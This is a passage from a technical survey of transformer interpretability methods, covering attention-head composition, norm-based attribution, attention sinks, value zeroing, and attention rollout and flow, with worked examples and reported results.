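If composition were rare, we could read most attention patterns directly. Elhage and colleagues tested whether value composition mattered in a two-layer attention-only model. They froze the patterns and reran the model, first allowing no paths through heads, then adding paths through one head, then paths through two. The fall in the model's error at each step measures what the added paths contribute. Paths through two heads contributed little, so the researchers concluded that the virtual heads formed by these paths weren't important in this model.

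The number of possible virtual heads grows quickly with depth. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and there are 9,504 ways to pair one with a head in a later layer. Elhage and colleagues suspect that virtual heads matter much more in larger models, but their experiments don't test this.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" scored query and key composition for each pair of heads by multiplying the earlier head's OV circuit by the later head's QK circuit and comparing the size of the product with the sizes of the two matrices. The original diagram showed key composition between one first-layer head and some second-layer heads, and almost nothing else. This was partly because of a bug that reordered the matrices inside the product. Reordering doesn't affect eigenvalues, but it changes the size measure, and the result happened to respond strongly to induction and weakly to other kinds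 of composition. The corrected diagram still shows the main link, but two of the induction heads also rely on another head, which attends to the last several tokens. Even this tiny model had more composition than the paper first reported, which slightly weakens the case for reading attention patterns directly.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, object that the corrected score can be high because two matrices share a few dominant directions, even when the heads' subspaces overlap little. Their score measures the overlap and ignores the strength of each direction. The two scores rank all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small similarly, with rank correlations from 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either score, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19, so which heads appear to work together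 depends on the score used.

Their measure finds query and key links that match circuits already known from experiments, including links from previous-token heads to induction heads. Only one of the 20 strongest value links joined two heads with known roles, which made these links hard to interpret. Value composition may still be important, since the known roles come mostly from one task about names. Both scores show only which heads can communicate. Whether they do on a given text depends on the attention patterns.

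For the original framework, Elhage and colleagues studied models with at most two layers and no feed-forward layers. Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and they estimate that less than a third of a large model's parameters could be understood without dealing with these layers. Because feed-forward layers are not linear, a model that includes them is not linear even when its attention patterns are frozen. A head's output may also affect the model's prediction only through what a later feed-forward layer does with it. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding even the one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single OV circuit written out in full has about 2.5 billion entries, too many for a person to take in.

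### Which half can we read?

Most work on attention looks at patterns, because we can print them and see which words they pick out. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, describes the QK circuit, which determines where a head looks, as comparatively readable, and the OV circuit, which determines what it moves, as opaque. When an ordinary 12-layer model continued "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst", its feed-forward layers wrote vectors that translated into sensible groups of words, such as superlatives, but its attention heads' outputs translated into incoherent lists, with "worst" ranked below 44,000th.

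Oskin's remedy is to train models whose value vectors are readable from the start, by passing each value through a sigmoid function:

v = σ(W_V x)

Every entry then lies between 0 and 1 and can stand for the degree to which some property holds at a token. With extra training pressure towards clear-cut values, 44% to 62% of the entries became selective detectors in models with 125 million parameters. These models scored about the same as a conventional model on most language tests, though Oskin trained each design only once. The method leaves W_O unconstrained, so we can read what the head detects but not what it writes. Tying the output to the vocabulary to make it readable failed because the heads learned to write the same constant regardless of the text.

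In the QK half, the attention pattern is readable but the circuit that produces it is not, and researchers at Anthropic who have worked on both halves consider understanding that circuit the harder problem. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report a practical method for finding where information moves and what it is, and say their biggest remaining question is why models attend where they do. They tried to rebuild attention patterns from matched pairs of query and key features, but couldn't reproduce them closely with a reasonably small number of pairs active at once.

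Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, made more progress by using the score formula directly. If the vectors at both positions are sums of features, the score is a sum of products, one for each pair of a query feature and a key feature, and researchers can list the largest products. The team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to whether a banana is yellow. Two groups of heads could attend from the colour word to "banana". A "yellow" query feature paired with a "banana" key feature raised the score in the first group and lowered it in the second, and "red" had the opposite effects. The first group's output represented the property as plausible, and the second's represented the statement as discordant. When the team weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the queries alone, the first group attended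 less to "banana", the second attended more, and the answer changed from yes to no.

In this example, the answer depends on whether the heads attend at all. A reader who knew what each group of heads writes could get the answer from the heatmaps, but a heatmap averaged over all heads might look much the same for a yellow banana and a red one. The experiment is good evidence about this prompt and a few similar ones, including an arithmetic problem where the same heads seemed to check the answer. One gap in the method is that it explains each position's score separately, while the softmax sets each attention weight relative to all the scores, so a head may attend to a word mainly because every other word scored low. Kamath and colleagues can see the negative terms but have to look for the important ones by hand.

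*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) approaches the same problem by comparing texts that differ in one property. In tests on heads trained with known properties, the method recovered the right directions in the queries and keys, a check that experiments on commercial models can't provide.

A single head may also be the wrong unit to study. Jermyn and colleagues trained a model of one attention layer in which each feature could travel through a mixture of heads, and compared it with a version that tied each feature to one head. The single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and its features were harder to interpret. They also found signs that where information moves is linked to what information moves, so studying the two circuits separately, as the algebra allows, may miss something.

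Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view by a different method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces, chosen so that only a few are needed for any one text. The pieces in the attention layers typically spanned several heads. For example, one pair detected "it" followed by a verb such as "is". If computations are spread across heads in this way, each head's attention pattern mixes parts of several computations, so its heatmap is hard to interpret even when the heads don't compose.

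## Measuring the size of what is moved

It is hard to find out why a head attends to a word, but easy to measure how much it takes from that word. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed ranking source tokens by the length of the whole weighted vector that each adds to a head's output:

‖A_ij W_O W_V x_j‖ = A_ij · ‖W_O W_V x_j‖

The double bars stand for a vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Kobayashi and colleagues call this method norm-based analysis. It needs only one run of the model and works even on short texts, where effective attention is usually identical to ordinary attention.

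### One head, three rankings

Suppose a head reads three tokens, and its vectors have only two entries.

| Token | Weight | W_O W_V x_j | Weighted vector | Length | Part along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | (0.1, 0) | (0.08, 0) | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Second | 0.15 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.30) | 0.30 | 0 |
| Third | 0.05 | (4, 0) | (0.20, 0) | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The head writes the sum of the weighted vectors, (0.28, 0.30). A heatmap of the weights would highlight the first token, which added almost nothing to this sum. Norm-based analysis ranks the second token highest.

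Suppose the direction (1, 0) raises the logit of the word the model predicts, and the direction (0, 1) has no effect on it. The last column shows how far each weighted vector extends along (1, 0). The third token has the largest value in this column. The second token contributed the longest vector, but that vector has no effect on the logit.

Each ranking measures something different. The weight is the token's share of the average, the length is the amount the head wrote because of that token, and the last column is the token's direct effect on one output. The length is therefore a better measure of what a head moved from each token than the weight is, though it gives only the amount. The last column comes closest to measuring which token mattered for the prediction, but we can compute it only if we know which direction counts. We usually don't know this for a head in a lower layer, because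 its output passes through many more layers.

### BERT and the separator token

Before norm-based analysis, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) studied BERT's raw attention weights on 1,000 Wikipedia passages in *What Does BERT Look At?*. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention went to the separator token. Most passages had 128 tokens, including two separators, so equal weights would have given the separators about 1/64 of the attention.

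Clark and colleagues suspected that heads in BERT attend to the separator when their function doesn't apply to the current word. For example, one head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs, and for words that aren't nouns it attends mostly to the separator. They doubted that the separator collects a summary of the passage for other heads to read, because the heads that update it give over 90% of their attention to the two separators and so gather almost nothing from the words. They also computed how sensitive BERT's training loss is to each attention weight. From layer 5, where attention to the separator becomes high, the loss becomes much less sensitive to that attention, and the sensitivity is very small.

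Kobayashi and colleagues ran the same analysis on 992 of these passages with lengths in place of weights, and the separator's large share disappeared. The separator's weight and the length of its transformed vector, ‖W_O W_V x_j‖, had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the vector a head takes from the separator tends to be shorter when the weight is larger. The correlation was −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens.

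This finding supports Clark and colleagues' guess and supplies the mechanism. It also explains the small gradients they measured. If the other weights stay fixed, raising the separator's weight by 0.01 changes the head's output by 0.01 times the separator's transformed vector, so when that vector is short, the output hardly changes. The small gradients and the short vectors are therefore largely two measurements of the same fact. In the heatmap, BERT's middle layers appear to attend mostly to punctuation and markers, but those tokens contribute little to the output.

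The correction is smaller for ordinary words. Within a typical head, the length of the transformed vector varies by about 22% around its average, so correcting for length mostly reorders tokens whose weights were already close. The lengths vary much more in some heads, ranging from 0.96 to 12.66 in the most variable one.

Length also depends on how common a word is. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words by frequency, with the most common first, and found a correlation of 0.75 between a word's rank and the length of its vector, so rarer words tend to have longer vectors. The correlation between rank and attention weight was only 0.06. Without the markers and punctuation, the correlations were 0.69 for length and 0.28 for weight. They conclude that BERT reduces the influence of common words by shortening their vectors, which makes sense for a model trained to predict missing words. But a heatmap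 of lengths will therefore tend to highlight rare words whatever the task, which may make the heatmap plausible without making it faithful to the model's computation.

Elhage and colleagues use a similar measure, the value-weighted attention pattern, which multiplies each attention weight by the length of the value vector, A_ij · ‖W_V x_j‖. They adopted it because heads often attend to a default token when nothing in the text matches, and the value vector there is small. For example, when the current word hasn't appeared earlier in the text, their induction heads attend to the first token and do almost nothing. The value-weighted pattern leaves out W_O, which can stretch some directions and shrink others, so the two measures can rank tokens differently. Kobayashi and colleagues' version is more complete because it measures the vector the head adds to the residual stream.

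### Word alignment in translation

Kobayashi and colleagues also compared the lengths of weighted vectors with human word alignments in translation. They trained a German-to-English transformer from five random starting points, then aligned each English word with the German word that had either the largest attention weight or the longest weighted vector. They scored both methods by alignment error rate, where lower is better.

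At each step, a transformer translating into English takes in the word it has just written and predicts the next one, so it isn't obvious which of the two words its attention belongs to. When it takes in "a" and is about to write "student", earlier layers attend to "ein" and later layers to "Schüler". The researchers tried assigning the attention to each word.

| Alignment error rate | Aligned with the word about to be written | Aligned with the word just taken in |
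|---|---|---|
| Weights, average over layers | 68.4 | 68.5 |
| Lengths, average over layers | 62.9 | 60.4 |
| Weights, best layer | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| Lengths, best layer | 41.4 | 25.0 |

Vector lengths give better alignments than attention weights in every row. The best layer scores 25.0 (lower is better), somewhat better than fast_align (28.4) and worse than GIZA++ (21.0), two standard word-alignment programs. Most of the gain comes from tokens with large weights but short vectors, such as the end-of-sentence marker, which no longer attract false alignments.

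The choice of word made a bigger difference than the choice of measure. Assigning attention to the word just taken in, rather than the word about to be written, cut the best weight-based error by 18 points. Switching from weights to lengths then cut it by another 5, though the weight-based score had a standard deviation of 3.7 between runs. Picking the best layer requires knowing the right alignments. Kobayashi and colleagues avoided this by choosing the layer with the longest average contributions, which also gave an error of 25.0. But the same rule gave 83.0 when they aligned with the word about to be written, and they have no explanation for the contrast.

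These scores show that lengths recover links that people recognise. A translation model may not rely on those links, so a low error rate is only indirect evidence that the lengths are faithful.

### Adding the rest of the layer

BERT applies layer normalisation right after adding the heads' outputs to the residual stream. The normalisation subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and rescales each entry by a learned factor. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) extended the method to all these steps in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*.

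Normalisation looks like an obstacle because dividing by the spread depends on every contribution at once. But for a given text the spread is a single number, which we can read off after running the model. If y is the total and y_j is the part that came from token j, then

LN(y) = Σ_j (y_j − mean(y_j)) / spread(y) ⊙ γ + β

where γ holds the learned scaling factors, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and β is a learned constant. The output is again an exact sum with one vector per source token, and we can measure the length of each.

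Kobayashi and colleagues then split this sum in two. One part comes from other tokens. The other comes from the token itself, either through its attention to itself or through the residual stream. They define the mixing ratio as

length of the part from other tokens / (length of that part + length of the part from the token itself)

The average ratio depends heavily on which steps they include.

| Measure | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
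|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Lengths, attention only | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Weights, assuming the residual stream counts for half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Lengths, with the residual stream | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Lengths, with the residual stream and normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

By this measure, each layer leaves a word's vector mostly as it was and attention adds a modest correction, although the raw weights make it look as if the vector is rebuilt almost entirely from other words. The ratio is 15% in BERT-large and 37% in the much smaller BERT-tiny. It is higher for the blanks BERT has to fill in, which most need information from elsewhere, at 19% to 30% in the middle and upper layers. The low average may explain why Hassid and colleagues could replace attention patterns with constants with so little loss in performance, since the patterns control only a small part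 of each vector.

The ratio measures how much context one layer adds, not how much a word's vector depends on its neighbours overall, so a low ratio does not show that context hardly matters in BERT. Mohebbi and colleagues (2023) object in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* that the vector arriving through the residual stream already contains context from earlier layers, and the ratio counts all of it as the token's own. Small shares also add up. If each of twelve layers took 19% from other tokens and the shares simply multiplied, only about 8% of the final vector would trace back to the token itself, though methods for combining such scores over layers have problems of their own.

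The normalisation result is also specific to BERT's design. Most current language models normalise a vector before each head processes it and don't normalise the sum afterwards, so they lack the step that lowered the ratio from 22% to 19%.

### Value zeroing

Mohebbi and colleagues measure a token's contribution by taking it away. At one layer, they replace the value vector of token j with zeros in every head while computing the update for position i, and run the rest of the layer as usual. The score is the cosine distance between the new output and the original:

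C_ij = 1 − cos(output at i without value j, output at i)

Value zeroing leaves the queries and keys unchanged, so the attention weights stay the same, whereas deleting a token from the input would change them. It also accounts for the feed-forward network, which every length-based score leaves out.

They tested it on sentences where one word determines the right answer. In "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne", a model has to choose "do" over "does" because of "pictures". BERT chose correctly 96% of the time, and 99% after fine-tuning, so a good score should be high for the cue word when the model fills the blank. Raw attention weights identified the cue words less well than random scores did. Lengths did much better, and value zeroing did best. The 2021 extension made it look as if BERT hardly used the cue words. This may be partly because the scores sum to 1 and the extension gives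 most of the total to the blank itself.

Next, they trained a small classifier on the vector at the blank in each layer to predict whether the answer was singular or plural. A score that correctly identifies which layers bring in the cue word should rise and fall with the classifier's performance. The correlation was 0.64 for value zeroing in the fine-tuned model, 0.56 for lengths, 0.17 for the 2021 extension and 0.08 for weights.

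In their last and most direct test, they blanked out each input word, measured how far the probability of the right answer fell, and compared the drop with each method's scores, combined over layers. In the fine-tuned model, value zeroing correlated with the drop at 0.31, lengths at 0.14, and weights at −0.07. This is the order we would hope for, but 0.31 is low, and value zeroing has a slight advantage because it is itself a removal method. The sentences were short and of a few grammatical kinds, and all three models were of the BERT type.

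### Attention sinks

In today's language models, which generate text from left to right, the first few tokens are the counterpart of the separator. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found this while trying to save memory, as described in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. A model that generates text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens. When they kept only those of the last 1,024 tokens of a book, the perplexity of Llama-2-13B rose to 5,158. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, expressed as the number of equally likely options it is choosing between. When they kept the first four tokens and the last 1,020, perplexity was 5.40.

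Xiao and colleagues showed that the content of the first four tokens of a 65,000-token book hardly mattered to the model's predictions. Replacing them with four line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60. Llama-2-7B's heads above the bottom two layers put much of their attention on the first token, whatever it was. Xiao and colleagues called such tokens attention sinks.

Sinks can distort any average of attention weights. Dangal and Shakya averaged weights by distance and found a sudden jump at exactly 100 tokens back, where the average in the smaller LLaMA was 3.7 times its value at 5 tokens. That position was the start of the text, so they dropped that distance from the analysis.

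Xiao and colleagues attribute attention sinks to the softmax, which forces a head to put its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant. The first token is a convenient place to put it because every later token can attend to that position. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training models with sigmoid attention, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 without making the weights sum to 1. These models developed no sinks at sizes up to 1 billion parameters. This is the best evidence for the softmax explanation, because the experiment changed the supposed cause and the sinks disappeared.

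Gu and colleagues also measured how common sinks are. In LLaMA3-8B, the first token received more than 30% of the attention on average in 99% of heads. With random tokens as input the figure was 91%, so the sink doesn't depend on the text making sense. The figure fell to zero when the input was one token repeated, because all positions then have the same internal vectors and attention spreads evenly across them. In the small models they trained, sinks appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 training steps.

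More recent work examines how the first token comes to attract so much attention and what the model gains from it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) traces sinks to the rule that each token can attend only to itself and earlier ones, so attention never updates the first token. It also suggests that sinks may let heads average less, which would slow the tendency of repeated averaging to make the vectors at different positions alike. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B, the first token's vector becomes extremely long around layer 2, where attention to it also jumps, and interprets the long vector as a precursor of the sink.

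The timing fits, but another experiment suggests that a very long vector helps create a sink without being strictly necessary. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) studied versions of GPT-2 that work without layer normalisation. In the ordinary medium-sized model, the length of the first token's vector grows from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3. Without normalisation it stays between about 300 and 500, much like any other token's. The sinks weakened too, but by less than that drop in length would suggest.

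### Do sinks contribute anything?

If sinks work like BERT's separator, their value vectors should be short. In LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's keys and values are much shorter than other tokens', even though its residual stream vector is far longer. This is possible because the model normalises each vector before a head uses it. Normalisation removes the extra length and leaves a vector that points almost entirely along its few enormous entries, a direction that W_V can map to a short value. The key is also short, but it points in nearly the same direction as other tokens' queries, so the score s_ij is still high. Gu and colleagues describe the sink as a bias in the keys that stores surplus attention and adds little to the output.

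In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) studied five models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families and found that the first token's value vector was typically between 0.05 and 0.30 times as long as a normal one in the same head. They also identified the source token with the largest product of attention weight and value length at each position. Despite its short value vector, the first token was the most frequent such source in 60% of the heads in LLaMA-3.2-1B and 51% of those in Gemma-7B.

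For example, suppose a head puts 0.90 of its attention on the sink, whose value vector has length 0.2, and splits the other 0.10 equally among 20 tokens whose value vectors have length 1. The sink contributes a vector of length 0.18, and each of the other tokens contributes one of length 0.005. Even if all 20 pointed the same way, their sum would have length only 0.10. Multiplying by length greatly reduces the sink's share, but the sink still ranks first.

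Averages also hide exceptions. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that only some sinks have small value vectors. Others have large ones and can dominate a head's output at many positions, so we have to measure a sink's value vector before dismissing the attention it receives.

The short vectors may still have an effect. Mudarisov and colleagues found that the sink's value vector consistently points slightly away from those of other tokens, at typical angles of about 96 to 102 degrees. They interpret this as a learned subtraction, in which attending to the sink removes a little of what the other tokens write. The angles are close to a right angle, so the effect per unit of length is small, but the same tilt appeared in all five models. A sink could also carry information through its attention weight. When every text starts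 with the same marker, the sink's vector is the same for every text, but the weight on it varies. If a head writes 0.9 times that vector when it finds no match and 0.1 times that vector when it finds one, its output gives later layers information about whether there was a match.

The memory experiment shows a third effect that lengths don't capture. If we remove the sink in the example above, the softmax divides all the attention among the remaining 20 tokens. Each weight rises from 0.005 to 0.05, so the head writes ten times as much of their content. This plausibly explains why Llama-2-13B collapsed when it lost four tokens that carried almost no information. Norm-based analysis and value zeroing would both give a perfect no-op sink a score of zero, because both measure what the token's vector adds while the weights stay fixed. But the sink's main function is to keep the other weights small,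 which a reader who knows what to look for can see in a heatmap of raw weights but not in a heatmap of lengths.

Models vary in how much they depend on the first tokens. Falcon-7B's perplexity rose only from 12.12 to 17.90 when Xiao and colleagues dropped them. They also trained a small model with a special learned token at the start of every text. Its perplexity was 18.01 with that token kept in memory and 1,235 without it.

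### What length leaves out

The first objection to using length is that the longest vector can point in a direction unrelated to the answer, as it did in the worked example. Value zeroing partly avoids this problem because it compares whole outputs of a layer, but it also gives all directions at that layer equal weight.

Vectors can also cancel. If one token contributes (0, 3) and another (0, −3), each has a length of 3 but their sum is zero. The balance condition that Wen, Liu and colleagues proved for nested brackets requires this cancellation for every matched pair. A heatmap of lengths would show every closed pair as a large contribution, even though its two vectors cancel. When Kobayashi and colleagues analyse a whole layer, they add up what all its heads take from a source token before measuring the length, so if two heads write opposite vectors, the score is zero. They still measure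 each source token separately, so their scores don't show cancellation between tokens.

Finally, a long vector matters only if a later part of the model reads it. Elhage and colleagues point out that each head reads from a small part of the residual stream, since its queries, keys and values typically have between a tenth and a hundredth as many entries as the stream. A head can write a long vector into directions that no later head reads. They also found hints that some heads and neurons erase what earlier layers wrote, to free up room. In that case a long vector may remove information rather than add it, and its length does not show which.

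Conversely, a token that moves very little can change what later heads do. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BOS Summary* on the first token of several language models, some of which also take images. Normally this token attends only to itself, so its vector contains nothing about the rest of the input. They let it attend to the whole prompt at a single layer and left the attention rule for every other token unchanged. In later layers, the sink became weaker and attention shifted towards the words and image patches of the prompt. Average accuracy on four image-and-text benchmarks rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points over the same models with step-by-step prompting. That gain is only slightly larger than the variation between runs, so the change in attention is the more interesting result. The first token's content affected where later heads attended through its keys as well as its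 values, and a score based on the length of what a head moves misses the effect through the keys.

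## Tracking attention across layers

Value zeroing and vector lengths describe one layer at a time. To find out which input words mattered for a prediction, we have to combine the layers, because above the first layer the weight on a position no longer measures attention to the original word there.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, illustrate the problem with a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", it has to use "key" and ignore "cabinets". The model takes its answer from the vector of a classification token. In the lowest layers, this token's attention weights differ clearly from word to word, but above layer three they are almost uniform, probably because all positions now carry similar information. Abnar and Zuidema propose two ways to estimate, from the attention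 weights alone, how much information from each input word reaches a position in the top layer.

### Rollout

Attention rollout treats a weight as the fraction of a vector that comes from a source, and follows these fractions down to the input:

1. In each layer, average the attention patterns of all heads into one table A.
2. Replace A with 0.5A + 0.5I, where I is the identity matrix (1 where a position meets itself, 0 elsewhere). The added term stands for the residual stream, which carries each position's own vector past the heads.
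3. Multiply the adjusted tables together, with the top layer's table on the left.

Each row of the product corresponds to one top-layer position and has one entry per input token, and the entries sum to 1. Suppose a two-layer model receives two tokens, and the first token can attend only to itself.

| Reading position | Layer 1 weights | Layer 1 adjusted | Layer 2 weights | Layer 2 adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
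| First | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Second | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.75) | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.6) |

In layer 2, the second position takes 0.4 of its vector from the first position, which contains only the first token. It takes the other 0.6 from its own position, where a quarter of the vector came from the first token in layer 1. The first token's share is therefore 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55, and the second token's is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. The layer 2 heatmap alone would show 0.8 for the first position and 0.2 for the second.

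### Flow

Attention flow starts from the same adjusted tables but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. A token's score is the maximum flow between the top position and that token, meaning the most that could pass between them without overfilling a pipe or losing anything at a junction. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so attention flow uses the smallest weight on each route, whereas rollout multiplies the weights together.

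In the example, the first token has two routes to the second position at the top. The route through the first position carries min(0.4, 1) = 0.4 and the route through the second carries min(0.6, 0.25) = 0.25, for a flow of 0.65. The second token has a single route, which carries min(0.6, 0.75) = 0.60. The two scores add up to 1.25 because the method computes each one as if the other token sent nothing. Flow therefore gives an upper limit on what could have passed from each token, while rollout gives one particular division of attention between them.

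### The first tests

Abnar and Zuidema replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. For 2,000 test sentences, they compared these changes with the classification token's scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which, like Kendall's τ, is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Correlation with replacing words | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
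|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention weights | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout up to this layer | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow up to this layer | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

At the top layer, rollout and flow both do far better than raw weights. They also correlate more strongly with gradients there, at 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow against 0.46 for raw weights. But raw weights from the first layer, where each position still represents its own word, do about as well as rollout does after all six layers. For this model, neither method would have helped much if someone already knew to look at the first layer.

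The results were much weaker on DistilBERT trained for sentiment. Over 100 sentences, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Abnar and Zuidema also looked at individual sentences. In one that the small model got wrong, rollout and flow both gave a high score to a plural noun that wasn't the verb's subject, and making that noun singular flipped the model's decision. This is decent evidence that the noun caused the error, though it comes from one sentence.

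### What the multiplication assumes

Abnar and Zuidema derive rollout by writing a layer's output as its input vectors plus their attention-weighted average. This would be exact, apart from scale, if every head copied the vectors it attends to unchanged and the model had no other parts. Real heads also transform those vectors through an OV circuit, which rollout leaves out. Rollout computes only the attention patterns of Elhage and colleagues' virtual heads, so it can assign a high weight to a link that carried almost no information.

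Averaging the heads treats them as equally important, although Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that only some heads in Phi-3.5-mini attended to the relevant words.

The fixed weight of one half for the residual stream is also far too low for BERT, where Kobayashi and colleagues measured that about 81% stays in place at each layer. Over twelve layers, that share would leave about 8% of the original token, while a half would leave only 0.5¹², or about 0.02%.

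Rollout also leaves out feed-forward layers and doesn't use the model's output. For a review that praises the food and complains about the service, it produces the same heatmap whether we want to explain the evidence for "positive" or for "negative". *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) makes this point about image classifiers, where rollout estimates what reaches the classification token regardless of which class scores highest. Because attention weights are never negative, rollout also can't show that a word counted against a prediction.

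Abnar and Zuidema warned that they were making many simplifying assumptions, and used only attention weights so that their methods would work on any transformer. Rollout has stayed in use because of that convenience, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still lists it as one of two standard attribution methods for transformers.

### Is flow a fair division of credit?

In game theory, when a group of players earns a payoff together, a player's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the payoff, averaged over every order in which the players could join. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) proved in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* that attention flows are Shapley values when the players are tokens in the same layer. They recommended flow partly because Shapley values have guaranteed properties, for example that a player who never changes the payoff gets zero.

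The proof runs the maximum-flow algorithm once, on the whole network, and defines the payoff of a group of tokens as the flow that passes through its members. If token i carries f_i, adding it to any group raises the payoff by f_i, because tokens in the same layer don't feed into one another. The average increase over all orders in which the tokens can be added is therefore also f_i.

Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, object that tokens in the same layer can still compete for capacity elsewhere in the network. In the two-token example, the first token can carry 0.65 alone and the second 0.60, but together they can carry only 1.00 because they share the pipe of capacity 0.6. If we recompute the flow for each group of tokens, the second token adds 0.60 when it is added first and 0.35 when it is added after the other, so its Shapley value is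 the average, 0.475. The first token's Shapley value is 0.525, and neither token's Shapley value matches its flow score.

The proof avoids this problem by never recomputing the flow, but it then requires the flow to be unique. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, point out that the flow usually isn't unique. In the example, the first token can carry anything from 0.40 to 0.65 of a total flow of 1.00, with the second carrying the rest, so the scores depend on which solution the algorithm finds. When they built the same network in two equivalent ways, the token scores differed for every sentence they tried. They add a penalty that grows as the flow in a pipe nears its limits, which leaves exactly one solution. This makes the scores reproducible, though a different penalty could pick a different solution.

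The choice of game matters more than either objection. Any list of numbers can be the Shapley values of some game, because we can define each group's payoff as the sum of its members' numbers. Metzger and colleagues do this with separately computed flows and call the result trivial. The same construction works for one position's raw attention weights, although Ethayarajh and Jurafsky claim to prove that no game has attention weights as its Shapley values. Showing that numbers are Shapley values is therefore informative about the model only if the payoff measures something about the model.

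Here the payoff is the total flow. For a single top-layer position, such as the classification token, this total is always 1. It can't exceed 1 because the position's adjusted weights sum to 1, and it reaches 1 because rollout is itself a flow that delivers the full amount. The payoff is therefore the same whether the model's confidence is 51% or 99%. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that the total flow doesn't reflect whether a prediction is correct but say that it reflects the model's confidence, which isn't true in this case. Measuring which words mattered would require a game whose payoff is the model's output with the missing words blanked out. Solving that game exactly takes one model run for every subset of the words, or about 524,000 runs for a 19-word sentence, whereas computing flow doesn't require rerunning the model.

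Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's results suggest that what these methods mainly lack is information about the model's output. They masked between 10% and 90% of the words, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured the average fall in the predicted class's probability. On film-review sentences (SST-2), the fall was 0.32 for rollout, 0.35 for raw attention and 0.37 for the repaired flow. It was 0.43 when they multiplied each weight by its gradient, which depends on the output. On IMDB, the repaired flow did slightly worse than raw attention (0.31 against 0.33), while the version with gradients scored 0.50.

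### Better numbers in the same product

*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) kept rollout's multiplication but used better inputs. It replaced the attention weights with Kobayashi and colleagues' vector lengths, used the measured share of the residual stream instead of a half, and included both normalisation steps in a BERT layer. The researchers compared the resulting rankings with those from a gradient method (the gradient multiplied by the word's embedding) on BERT models fine-tuned for three tasks. The table shows the rank correlations.

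| Multiplied through the layers | Sentiment (SST-2) | Inference (MNLI) | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, residual stream fixed at one half (rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Weights, measured residual stream | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Lengths, residual stream fixed at one half | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Lengths, measured residual stream | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, with the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
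| The same, with both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Plain rollout's ranking was almost unrelated to the gradient ranking in these models, and on sentiment it was somewhat reversed. Correcting either the weights or the residual stream helps, and correcting both helps most. In the fifth row, including only one of the two normalisations destroys the agreement, even though it is more complete than including neither. The same partial correction, Kobayashi and colleagues' 2021 extension, also did badly in Mohebbi and colleagues' tests. Accounting for more of the model's components evidently doesn't guarantee a better answer until all of them are included.

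A high correlation with gradients shows only that two methods agree. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, used a more direct test, and also changed how to measure a contribution. Length ignores direction, and in some models a few entries are so large that they dominate the length of every vector. Their method, ALTI, asks how close each token's contribution t_j comes to the layer's actual output y_i:

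contribution of j to i ∝ max(0, ‖y_i‖₁ − ‖y_i − t_j‖₁)

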